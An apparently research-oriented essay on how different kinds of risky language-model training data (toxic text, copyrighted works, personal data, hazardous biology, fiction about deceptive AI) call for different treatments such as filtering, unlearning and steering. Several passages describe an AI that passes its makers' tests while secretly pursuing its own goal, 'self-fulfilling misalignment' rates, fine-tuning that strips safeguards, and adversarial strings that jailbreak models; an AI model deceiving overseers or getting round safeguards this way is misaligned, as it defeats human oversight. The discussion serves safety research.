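# Why treating all risky training data alike distorts safety decisions

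## Five kinds of risky training data and the argument against one label

Risky training data is text that may cause harm if a developer uses it to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It includes at least five kinds of text: toxic text, copyrighted works, personal data, hazardous knowledge (technical knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm, especially with biological or chemical weapons) and text that may teach a model to deceive. Developers often group several of these under one heading, such as "harmful data" or "safety filtering". Whether one heading is good enough depends on how each kind of text affects the model and people outside it.

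### How developers train a model and choose its data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a corpus, much of it from the public web, and predicts each next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts, styles and some ability to reason, none of which anyone programmed. The corpus is too large for anyone to read beforehand. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of Beam's corpus as 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and train them further.

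A pretrained model continues any text in whatever way seems likely. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then reward some of its own answers and penalise others, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further step in which developers combine the model with other components, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

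Developers have weaker tools for problems they leave until late in training. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls pretraining the key stage at which models develop their core representations of knowledge, and post-training leaves much of that in place. Safeguards that developers add to open-weight models afterwards tend to be shallow. A few hundred steps of further training can usually undo them, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

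Developers first choose which sites to crawl and which archives to license. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which surveys 55 technical reports, notes that BERT, an early Google model, was trained only on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Today's larger corpora leave less room to be selective, so developers collect widely and clean the data afterwards.

Filtering removes documents, or parts of them, from the corpus before training. Most developers use simple rules, such as lists of unwanted web addresses or swear words, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues designed a more elaborate filter for biology that could serve as a stand-in for knowledge about weapons. A program checks every document against a list of terms such as "pathogen". More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than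 two of the terms and stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small model trained to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology, which scores each document. The filter removes those that score above a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the worrying papers but also removes many harmless ones.

Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text. The web is full of copies, and a model is more likely to memorize and later reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. Deduplication removes extra copies regardless of their content and leaves one copy of everything in the data.

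Developers can also add text to raise the share of a chosen kind of document in the training data, which is called upsampling. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had language models write millions of documents about AI systems that behave well under pressure, and added enough of them to make up about 1% of the training data.

After training, only two options remain, removal and suppression, and people often confuse them because both are called "machine unlearning". Removal means producing the model that would have resulted without certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the dependable way to do this for today's large models is to train a new one from scratch, which is very expensive. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely but leaves what the model learned in place. *SoK* (2025),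 a survey of unlearning methods, presents suppression as more pragmatic because a developer can apply it to the prompt, the model's internal states or its output. Much of what is called unlearning is suppression. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most approximate methods leave the information recoverable inside the model, even when tests of its outputs suggest success. Suppression is also harder with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's output filter.

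### Five documents

Suppose a developer's crawler collects five documents: an abusive forum post, a novel from a pirate site, a leaked medical record, a laboratory paper on a dangerous virus, and a story in which an AI deceives its makers. The developer has some reason to worry about each.

The forum post is a string of slurs against an ethnic group, written in the middle of an argument about football. It contains no secret and no useful know-how. A model could pick up a manner of speaking from it, but it would pick that up from thousands of similar posts anyway, so this one probably makes no noticeable difference. Subject matter is a poor guide to toxicity. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) distinguish toxic pages, which promote harm, from topical pages, which discuss it. They criticise filters that use only the labels "safe" and "toxic", because these may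 throw out a medical article on suicide prevention. By their count, toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%.

The novel may be the best-written text in the whole corpus. It may contain nothing offensive or dangerous, and a model would very likely gain from it. But its author has a legal right to control copies, and neither the pirate site nor the developer asked permission. Cooper and colleagues point out that building a dataset, training a model and generating an output may each involve copying, and that under United States law the defence of "fair use" may excuse some of these copies and not others. Any infringement may therefore be complete before the model generates any text. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* examines the use of protected works in developing AI. A law firm's summary, Cline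 Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that discarding the data after training does not affect the infringement analysis.

The medical record can harm the patient, whose name, date of birth and diagnosis it contains. It is polite, and its accuracy is part of the problem. One such record is enough to do harm, unlike a single forum post. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data, but how far that right applies to a trained model is still disputed. Cooper and colleagues add two complications. If the complaint is that the patient never consented to the use of the record, stopping the model from repeating it may not address the complaint. And a model without the record may still guess the diagnosis from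 what it learned about similar people and from details a user supplies in the prompt.

The laboratory paper worries a developer because a model might gain a dangerous capability from such papers and pass it on to a user who means harm. The paper need not violate anyone's rights, since its authors published it in a journal, and vaccine researchers find it useful. Bengio and colleagues give virology papers as an example of data that might make a model better at assisting with potentially harmful biology. It is less clear how much any particular paper contributes to that ability. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, which would make such knowledge a good target for filtering. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model can also assemble dangerous knowledge from innocuous material, and note that the formulas of toxic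 molecules follow from what a high school chemistry course teaches.

In the story, an AI passes every test that its makers set while secretly working towards a goal of its own. It is fiction, and the author may even have licensed it for training. The worry is that it might affect the model's disposition. Post-training casts the model as an AI assistant, and the model has already learned patterns of how AIs behave from pretraining. A model trained on many depictions of scheming AIs may be more likely to act like one, a danger that Tice and colleagues call "self-fulfilling misalignment". Unlike the harm from the virus paper, this harm can occur without a malicious user, although a developer might label both texts "dangerous content".

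Each of the five documents needs a different edit, so an editor who knew only that they were all "harmful" would not know which edit to make. The forum post could be reworded civilly and still keep its opinion about the football. Rewording would not help the patient, whose name and other identifying details need to be removed. The novel could stay as it is if the author granted a licence. Without one, a short plot summary in fresh words would raise far less difficulty, because copyright protects expression and not ideas. None of these changes would help with the virus paper, which would need its method cut, and the method is most of the paper. The story could keep its prose and setting if the AI made a different choice at the end. Tice and colleagues did something similar when they generated documents on the same scenarios with the AI taking the good option.

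### The argument in premises

The case against treating all this text alike runs as follows:

1. The harms arise at different places.
2. A treatment works only if it acts where the harm arises.
3. Developers decide on these risks, or report on them, under shared labels.
4. So a shared label leads to wrong choices of treatment, threshold or measure.

"Place" here means a point in the chain that runs from the developer's copying of a text, through the model's parameters and outputs, to what people do with those outputs. Copying the novel can be a legal wrong in itself, at the start of the chain, while the virus paper does harm only at the end, when someone uses the outputs in a laboratory. Cooper and colleagues draw the same distinctions when they argue that a model is not equivalent to its outputs or to the uses people make of them. One objection is that a document can belong to several categories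 at once (the virus paper is probably under copyright, and the novel may be full of slurs), so the places may overlap too much in practice to guide anyone.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a treatment must act where the harm arises, and some experiments give reason to take that claim seriously. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering training data kept most knowledge of the targeted biology out of their models, even through up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore it. They contrast this with other teams' experiments on toxic and generally harmful text, where filtering sometimes left models less robust against certain attacks. They hypothesize that filtering can keep out knowledge but does not reliably prevent a propensity, or tendency to behave in a certain way. The results of Tice and colleagues only partly fit this hypothesis. A model with ordinary training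 data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out text about AI helped, lowering the figure to 31%, but adding good examples lowered it to 9%. A natural objection is that deleting a document before training precedes every later harm, so it should work for all five kinds of data.

Examples of developers using one label for several kinds of risky data are easy to find in their publications, though these are weaker evidence of what developers do. Stranisci and Hardmeier identified eight filtering strategies and complain that recent technical reports describe them in very generic terms. For example, Reflection AI puts deduplication, personal data and sexual content together under "Safety Pretraining Data Filtering". Bengio and colleagues, explaining data curation to policymakers, also cover harmful content, duplicates, copyright, privacy and dangerous knowledge in two consecutive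 sentences. But a common heading can cover separate decisions. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for training safety classifiers, includes copyright infringement, personal privacy and toxicity in one scheme of harms, with a separate count for each category.

A threshold, measure or remedy that suits one kind of risky data can be wrong for another. The classifier of Mendu and colleagues caught 81% of the toxic pages in their test set. That may be adequate for forum posts, since a model's tone depends on the bulk of its training text, but a filter for medical records with the same success rate would leave about one patient in five exposed. The percentage of documents a filter removed may be informative about toxicity, but it has no bearing on whether the developer had a right to copy a novel. And a developer who treats a story about a deceptive AI as harmful data and deletes it may overlook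 the more effective option of adding better stories.

The argument also assumes that the label influences decisions, so that people who group the five kinds of data together on paper come to handle them with the same tool or judge them by the same number. A defender of the common label can answer that it is only a word, and that one pipeline under one responsible team is cheaper to run and easier to audit than five.

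## Copying one document and learning a pattern from many

A model can copy a particular text closely, or it can learn something that many texts share, such as a fact, a style or a habit. If a developer deletes a document before training, the model cannot copy it, but the deletion has almost no effect on a pattern that hundreds of other documents also support. Whether deletion is sensible therefore depends largely on how much of the model's behaviour comes from that document alone.

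### What one document contributes

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a way to measure this for classifiers, programs that put a label such as "cat" on an input such as a photo. An example's memorization score is the chance that the model gets it right after training with it, minus the chance that the model gets it right after training without it. For training data D and an example i:

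mem(i) = Pr[right on i after training on D] − Pr[right on i after training on D without i]

These are probabilities because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. A cat photo wrongly labelled "chair" scores close to 1, because a model trained on it may answer "chair", but no model would get that answer from other photos. An ordinary cat photo with the right label scores close to 0, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photos. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

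Cross-influence is the same subtraction with the test on a different example, j:

xinf(i → j) = Pr[right on j after training on D] − Pr[right on j after training on D without i]

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use both measures, and describe memorization as an example's influence on itself.

Suppose one document in a corpus gives a woman's home address, and 500 papers state the temperature at which a certain enzyme stops working. The numbers below are invented.

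| Left out of training | Model's task | Chance of success with all the data | Chance without the documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one document with the address | Give the address | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| One of the 500 papers | Give the temperature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| All 500 papers | Give the temperature | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The address has a memorization score of 0.80. Each of the 500 papers has a score of zero and a cross-influence of zero on the other 499, yet together they account for the whole 0.80. A developer who scored the papers one at a time would correctly conclude that no single paper mattered, but would miss their combined effect.

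Feldman's main result is that models trained never to memorize anything are less accurate. Real data contain many rare cases. When a case appears only once in training, a learner has no way to distinguish a fluke from the first member of a small group that will appear again. If it ignores all such cases, it gets the small groups wrong, so the most accurate learner has to memorize the flukes as well. Feldman calculates the effect for a dataset with 50,000 types of item, a few common and most rare. About 17% of the training examples appear only once, and a learner that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, later found that some memorized images markedly improve accuracy on similar-looking test images. An example can therefore have both a high memorization score and a high cross-influence.

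Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to language models by measuring how many of a document's tokens a model predicts correctly. Comparing only two models would have been too noisy, so for each of three collections of text they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They then compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. Oddly formatted text scored highest, including a press release in capital letters at 0.65. Reports of particular events came next, while stock-market notices written from a template scored about 0.04. When they tested the models on new text, no single training document had much effect on the predictions for a typical passage. The models went through the data 60 times, far more than is usual for large models, so the scores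 are probably higher than a modern model's would be, and the ranking is more informative than the scores themselves.

### Copies and common phrases

The memorization score can mislead when a text has copies. If five websites carry the woman's address, leaving out one page changes very little, and the score falls towards zero. But the model has seen the address five times and is more likely to repeat it. Zhang and colleagues found that among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39), whereas studies that check what a model outputs find that repetition increases memorization. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a document is harmless. For an address, the developer should leave out every page that carries it and measure the effect of the whole group.

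Memorization also depends on the size of the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions, some once and others up to 256 times, into training corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so a model is more likely to memorize a password that appears once if the corpus is small. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus and placing it early in training, which gives developers two options besides deleting it.

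Tests that only check whether a model can reproduce a text can also overstate memorization, because a model may finish a sentence exactly as its training data did just because the ending is common. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example "The murder was committed by John Doe". Its test compares how likely an ending is after its original opening with how likely it is after thousands of random openings. The model has learned a common phrase if the ending is likely after almost any opening, and has probably memorized the passage if the ending is likely only after its own.

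By this test, 55 to 90% of the sequences that the usual method counts as memorized were merely common. Even among passages that each occur only once in the corpus, about 40% were common in this sense. The exact shares depend on cut-offs the researchers chose. They checked the test against Zhang and colleagues' measure on only 50 sequences, because each one required training another model, and found a correlation of 0.71. The invented table has a real counterpart in one of their training sets, where "United States of America" appears about 500 times and "Starlicide" once. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that deleting particular texts will largely fail when an output comes from a widespread phrase.

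### Untraining and unlearning

Researchers use the word "unlearning" both for undoing the effect of particular documents and for undoing a whole pattern. Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words, based on a distinction in statistics between training and learning. Training means fitting a model to a finite set of examples, and learning means doing well on new examples from the same source. Untraining therefore reverses the effect of training on certain examples. Unlearning removes the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent, including what the model picked up from examples nobody has listed.

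In both cases the developer supplies a "forget set" S, which is part of the training data D. Write A(D) for the model that training procedure A produces from D, and U for a procedure that alters the finished model. The two goals are:

Untraining: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D without S)

Unlearning: U(A(D), S, D) ≈ A(D without S_full)

S_full is the set of all examples in D that show the behaviour, and S contains some or all of them. The sign ≈ means that over many runs the two sides produce nearly the same spread of models. One precise version of untraining, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

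Pr[A(D without S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) is in R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell an altered model from a retrained one. The formula comes from differential privacy, a method of limiting how much any one record can affect a model.

For the woman's address, the one document is both S and S_full, so untraining and unlearning are the same task. For the enzyme, suppose the developer supplies only one of the 500 papers. A model retrained without that paper would still know the temperature, so the correct way to untrain the paper is to leave the model unchanged. Unlearning would mean working out from that one paper which fact to remove, then producing a model like one that had never seen any of the 500.

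The effect of untraining therefore depends on the forget set. If the examples have low memorization scores and low cross-influence, nothing changes. If they have high scores but low cross-influence, as with the address, the model loses those examples and nothing else. If both are high, the model also gets worse at other things. This might happen with the only paper that explains a rare laboratory technique, if several other papers mention the technique without explaining it.

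Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for deleting personal data on request and for removing mislabelled examples or specific copyrighted passages. They use "unlearning" for removing dangerous knowledge, artistic styles and hidden triggers planted by an attacker. They call their definition of unlearning a sketch and acknowledge that it may be impossible in practice to list everything in S_full. They also exclude very general abilities, such as edge detection in an image model, because so many examples contribute to them that there may be no natural set to leave out. The same may well be true of a chatbot's tone or honesty, in which case even the ideal result of unlearning would be undefined.

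### Why removal and suppression do not guarantee each other

Triantafillou and colleagues judge both untraining and unlearning by comparing the result with a retrained model, so both are forms of removal. Suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely, needs no such comparison. Cooper and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope to achieve with unlearning and what the methods do, and two of them concern how removal relates to suppression.

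Suppression is not a substitute for removal, because the information may remain in the model and affect its outputs in other ways. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of the training set, filtering the outputs probably does not comply. Suppressed information can also come back. Experiments cited in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing the question, asking in another language or training the model a little further.

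Removing information from the training data also doesn't ensure that a model won't produce it. A model that never saw a particular phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some of these were personal photos that had Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey.

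In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing passages from the training data stops a model from reproducing them. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They then deleted those passages from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40% of them. Some of these passages had near-copies in the corpus, some remained in shorter pieces, and some were easy to predict, such as a sequence of numbers. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. Removal can therefore work well for exact wording if the developer defines a copy broadly enough.

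It is harder to decide which data to remove when the target is an idea rather than a single document. Cooper and colleagues imagine a developer trying to remove Spiderman from an image model. Deleting the copyrighted pictures would leave photos of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would ruin the model for many other uses. Suppression is also difficult, because a filter has to be trained on pictures of Spiderman before it can recognise and block them.

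The other three mismatches apply to both approaches. Two come from the gaps between a model, its outputs and how people use those outputs. The last is that any intervention may have side effects, such as worse answers on unrelated subjects or a block on legitimate parodies. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people who ask for removal often really want suppression. That seems plausible for dangerous instructions, but less so for the patient if the complaint is about consent.

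### How one word led to the wrong tests

"Unlearning" has thus become a shared label for several aims, much like "harmful data". In the published research, this shared label has led to several mistakes.

Some researchers expected a method built for one task to succeed at another. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples. This is expected because those methods aim to undo only the examples they receive.

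Other mistakes concern measurement. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. This is a reasonable check on untraining, but it can't show that dangerous knowledge has been removed, because a model can pass the test on every document in the forget set and still contain the same information from other sources.

Yoon and colleagues examined four well-known sets of tests for unlearning and found that they measure different things:

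- TOFU compares the altered model with one retrained without the forget set. Several later papers used TOFU but dropped the comparison, and counted it as success if the model no longer gave the original answers.
- MUSE makes the comparison when it tests for privacy leaks. When it tests for memorized wording and knowledge, it simply treats less overlap with the original text as better.
- RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, uses no retrained model, so Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of suppression.
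- WMDP measures whether a model does worse on questions about biological, chemical and cyber security. It does not involve a defined set of training documents at all.

Less overlap with the right answers is not always better. A model retrained without a document might still use general knowledge to answer a question about it partly correctly. A model that refuses every question would have almost no overlap, so it would look more successful than the retrained model it was supposed to match.

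Yoon and colleagues also describe a case in which a test of copying misses a learned pattern. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. If the test is whether the model can reproduce the solutions, the model can pass by refusing to answer, yet it may keep the general mathematical skill it gained from them. If the standard is instead a model retrained without the solutions, that skill should disappear too, unless the model would have acquired it anyway.

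Both groups of researchers want clearer terms, but their proposals conflict. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for making a model match one retrained without a specified set of documents, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining".

One alternative is to keep the word "unlearning" and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that these phrases are ambiguous, because "data" might refer to what the developer feeds into the method or to what the model loses. Feeding in a few documents could change nothing, remove just those documents or remove an entire concept. Another alternative is for each paper to state its own goal clearly. Triantafillou and colleagues answer that common terms would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable methods. This is a good reason to prefer common terms, but it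 does not show that clear individual statements would fail. Yoon and colleagues, by contrast, would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that each qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence of success.

It is less certain that the word caused these mistakes. Retraining a large model costs far more than checking its answers, so researchers might have relied on checking answers whatever they called their goal. But using the same word for deletion and behaviour change probably makes this substitution harder to notice. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) keeps the word but avoids the problem by reporting exact deletion separately from changes in the model's behaviour.

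### Where the five documents belong

The five documents from the developer's crawl can be arranged by how much their effect depends on a single text. Cooper and colleagues offer a helpful scale that runs from information that appears literally in the training data, through conclusions a model can draw from it, to broad concepts and skills.

The leaked medical record belongs at the end of the range where the risk comes from a single document. The patient's name and diagnosis may appear together nowhere else, so a model trained without the record could not simply repeat it. This placement is less certain if other sites have copied the leak or if the model can infer the diagnosis from similar patients.

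The novel comes next, at least for its exact sentences. But if it is famous, reviews and fan sites will quote it, and a model can learn its characters and style from them without the book. Cooper and colleagues count both "Spiderman" and "artistic style" as broad concepts. None of this affects a complaint about the copying itself.

The virus paper is the hardest to place. Much of its background biology is probably in hundreds of other papers, as the enzyme's temperature is, but a crucial step in its method may be in very few. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, which would make the paper more like the novel. However, Cooper and colleagues point out that a model can assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless sources, which would put the paper closer to patterns learned from many documents.

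The story about the deceptive AI is probably closer to the case of learning a pattern from many documents, because the worry is that a model picks up a general idea of how AIs behave. Tice and colleagues changed their model's behaviour by adding millions of documents, so their result doesn't show how much effect one story can have. A famous story may have more effect than a single document normally would, because thousands of other pages retell and discuss it.

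A model can learn the abusive forum post's manner of speaking from thousands of similar posts. If the post names a real person, though, that name and accusation may appear together nowhere else, in which case the model could learn that detail only from this post, as with the medical record.

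## Toxic text

Because no single abusive post makes much difference to a model, developers deal with toxic text in bulk, and many try to filter it out. Filtering makes a pretrained model less abusive, but also slightly worse at recognising abuse. Crude filters have also removed a lot of harmless text by and about minorities. Some experiments suggest that post-training can make a model civil more easily if its pretraining data included a fair amount of abuse.

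### What a toxicity score measures

In practice, "toxic" usually means that a classifier gives a text a high score. The best known is the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums that human raters had checked for profanity, insults, threats and hostility towards identity groups. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. The documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2023) points out that the API flags some neutral text and reflects the values of its raters.

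A classifier for short comments is awkward to use on web pages. Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character pieces and scored the page by its highest-scoring piece, so one nasty sentence could get a long article labeled toxic. Even so, the classifier caught only 51% of the toxic pages in their test set. Their own method, a detailed prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o, caught 79%.

The prompt covers hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health disinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. In each category, it uses intent to separate toxic pages from topical ones, which only discuss the harm. For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that calls for attacks on an ethnic group is toxic. Other documents are harder to classify.

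A court judgment that quotes the slur a defendant shouted at a neighbour is topical, because the judge repeats the slur only to rule on it. But a list of banned words would delete the judgment, and the Perspective API might flag it because of one paragraph. Most false alarms from the smaller classifier that Mendu and colleagues built for large-scale filtering were "reporting" pages, which relay a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. Measured against the GPT-4o labels, the classifier was right about only 59% of the pages it marked as toxic for hate and violence, and it found only 44% of the pages it should have marked. For sexual content, the figures were 92% and 88%.

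Reclaimed slang is also difficult to judge because its offensiveness depends on who is speaking, which a web page seldom makes clear. If two friends greet each other online with a word that began as a slur against their own group, they are neither attacking anyone nor discussing slurs, so the page is presumably safe. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people found one such word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A classifier that sees only the text can't take the speaker's identity into account.

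A survivor's account of abuse is still topical even if it repeats the abuser's threats word for word. Intent is a less reliable guide when an account contains usable detail. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may list the tricks she used to hide it in order to warn readers, but a reader could follow the list as instructions. Mendu and colleagues count recovery resources as topical and pro-anorexia communities as toxic, and her page resembles both.

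Web pages that discuss hate or violence are much more common than pages that promote it. In the three web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, 1.2 to 3.5% of pages discussed hate or violence and 0.2 to 0.3% promoted it, a ratio of between six and twelve to one. A filter that could not tell the two apart would mostly delete news, history and argument against hatred. These figures cover only English, and the categories leave out offences specific to one culture, such as advice to massage someone's head where people consider the head sacred.

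### Word lists and the text they removed

Early filters removed text regardless of intent. For example, Google researchers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

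Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These were 8% of the pages but contained 21% of the text, probably because a long page has more chances to include a listed word. They then sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. The largely sexual groups accounted for only 31% of the pages, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

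The list also affected some groups more than others. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In small samples of removed pages, 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with the word "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may misjudge some longer pages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

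Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work less well, for example in translation or search, for the people whose text is missing. They did not train models to test this. They recommend against word lists altogether, partly because people can express hatred without using a listed word.

Lists are still used, but some contain websites instead of words. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) dropped every page whose address was on a list of adult sites. This filter keeps a court judgment that contains one slur, unless its site is on the list, but it also keeps abuse on an ordinary forum.

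### Less abusive output, worse recognition

Longpre and colleagues measured how toxicity filters affect a model by training 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different versions of two corpora: C4 without its word-list filter, and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, code and academic papers. Some versions left out every document above a certain Perspective score. The researchers then tested how often each model produced toxic text and, after further training for the task, how well it recognised toxic text.

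The strictest filter, with a threshold of 0.3, removed 40% of the Pile. Toxic output fell by an average of 31% across three tests, and the average recognition score fell from 88.6 to 86.2. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 19% of the data and reduced toxic output by 27%. The old word list reduced it by 28% but removed 29% of the data.

Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting the roughly 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. The resulting model was the best of all those they compared at recognising toxic text, but its toxic output rose by 16%. They suggest filtering this way to train a model that recognises abuse.

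Toxicity filtering also made models worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects, by 2.7% on average at the strictest setting on C4. The researchers note that having less data might explain this. But a filter for writing quality that removed even more text slightly improved the answers, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation. Toxic text can also be well written. Books had some of the highest quality scores in the Pile and were also its most profane and sexually explicit part.

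Filtering greatly reduced toxic output and slightly reduced the model's ability to recognise toxic text. Part of the large reduction may be an artefact, because the Perspective API both selected the documents for deletion and scored much of the output. A filtered model might avoid text that the API rates as toxic without improving as much by other standards.

Longpre and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic output later. The value of this advice depends on how well those methods work on a model trained on more abusive text.

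### Adding 4chan to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4, which served as the clean text, and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so no model could do worse because it had seen less clean text. The share of 4chan rose from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, which raised the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice to reduce the effect of chance.

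Before post-training, models trained on more 4chan data generally produced more abusive text. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the average toxicity of the output rose from 41 out of 100 with no 4chan data to 50 with 10% 4chan data. General ability hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing would score 25%, the model without 4chan data scored 31.2% and the model with 20% 4chan data scored 32.8%. As in the experiments of Longpre and colleagues, models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising it.

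Li and colleagues also looked inside the models by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a model was reading a toxic text from the activity of one small component, an attention head. If a probe succeeds, that head carries usable information about toxicity. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none. More usefully, the model trained with 4chan data had more heads on which the probes were very accurate.

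They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. They steered the 30 most informative attention heads at three strengths. They also tried both ordinary fine-tuning on example answers and preference training, which makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones.

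| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

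Toxicity here is the Perspective score on ToxiGen. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means the method has damaged the model's general ability.

The model trained with 10% 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean model but ended up less toxic under every method. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, and did less damage. The size of the benefit depends heavily on the method, and was under two points for fine-tuning and about three for the prompt. It also depends on the test, since on a second set of prompts, weak steering of the 10% model only matched medium steering of the clean one.

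Beyond 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for their small models and advise other developers to find their own figure by experiment.

The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using a program that searches for odd strings of text that make a model comply. Without steering, the attack worked about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it worked on 46% of requests to the clean model and 38.5% of requests to the other. The difference is only 15 requests and might be due to chance.

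### Why more examples might help

Li and colleagues explain their results by what they call entanglement. A model represents a feature of a text, such as being toxic or being about medicine, as a direction in its internal activity. It has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and some of them overlap. If v is a direction of length 1, the entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature j:

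E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

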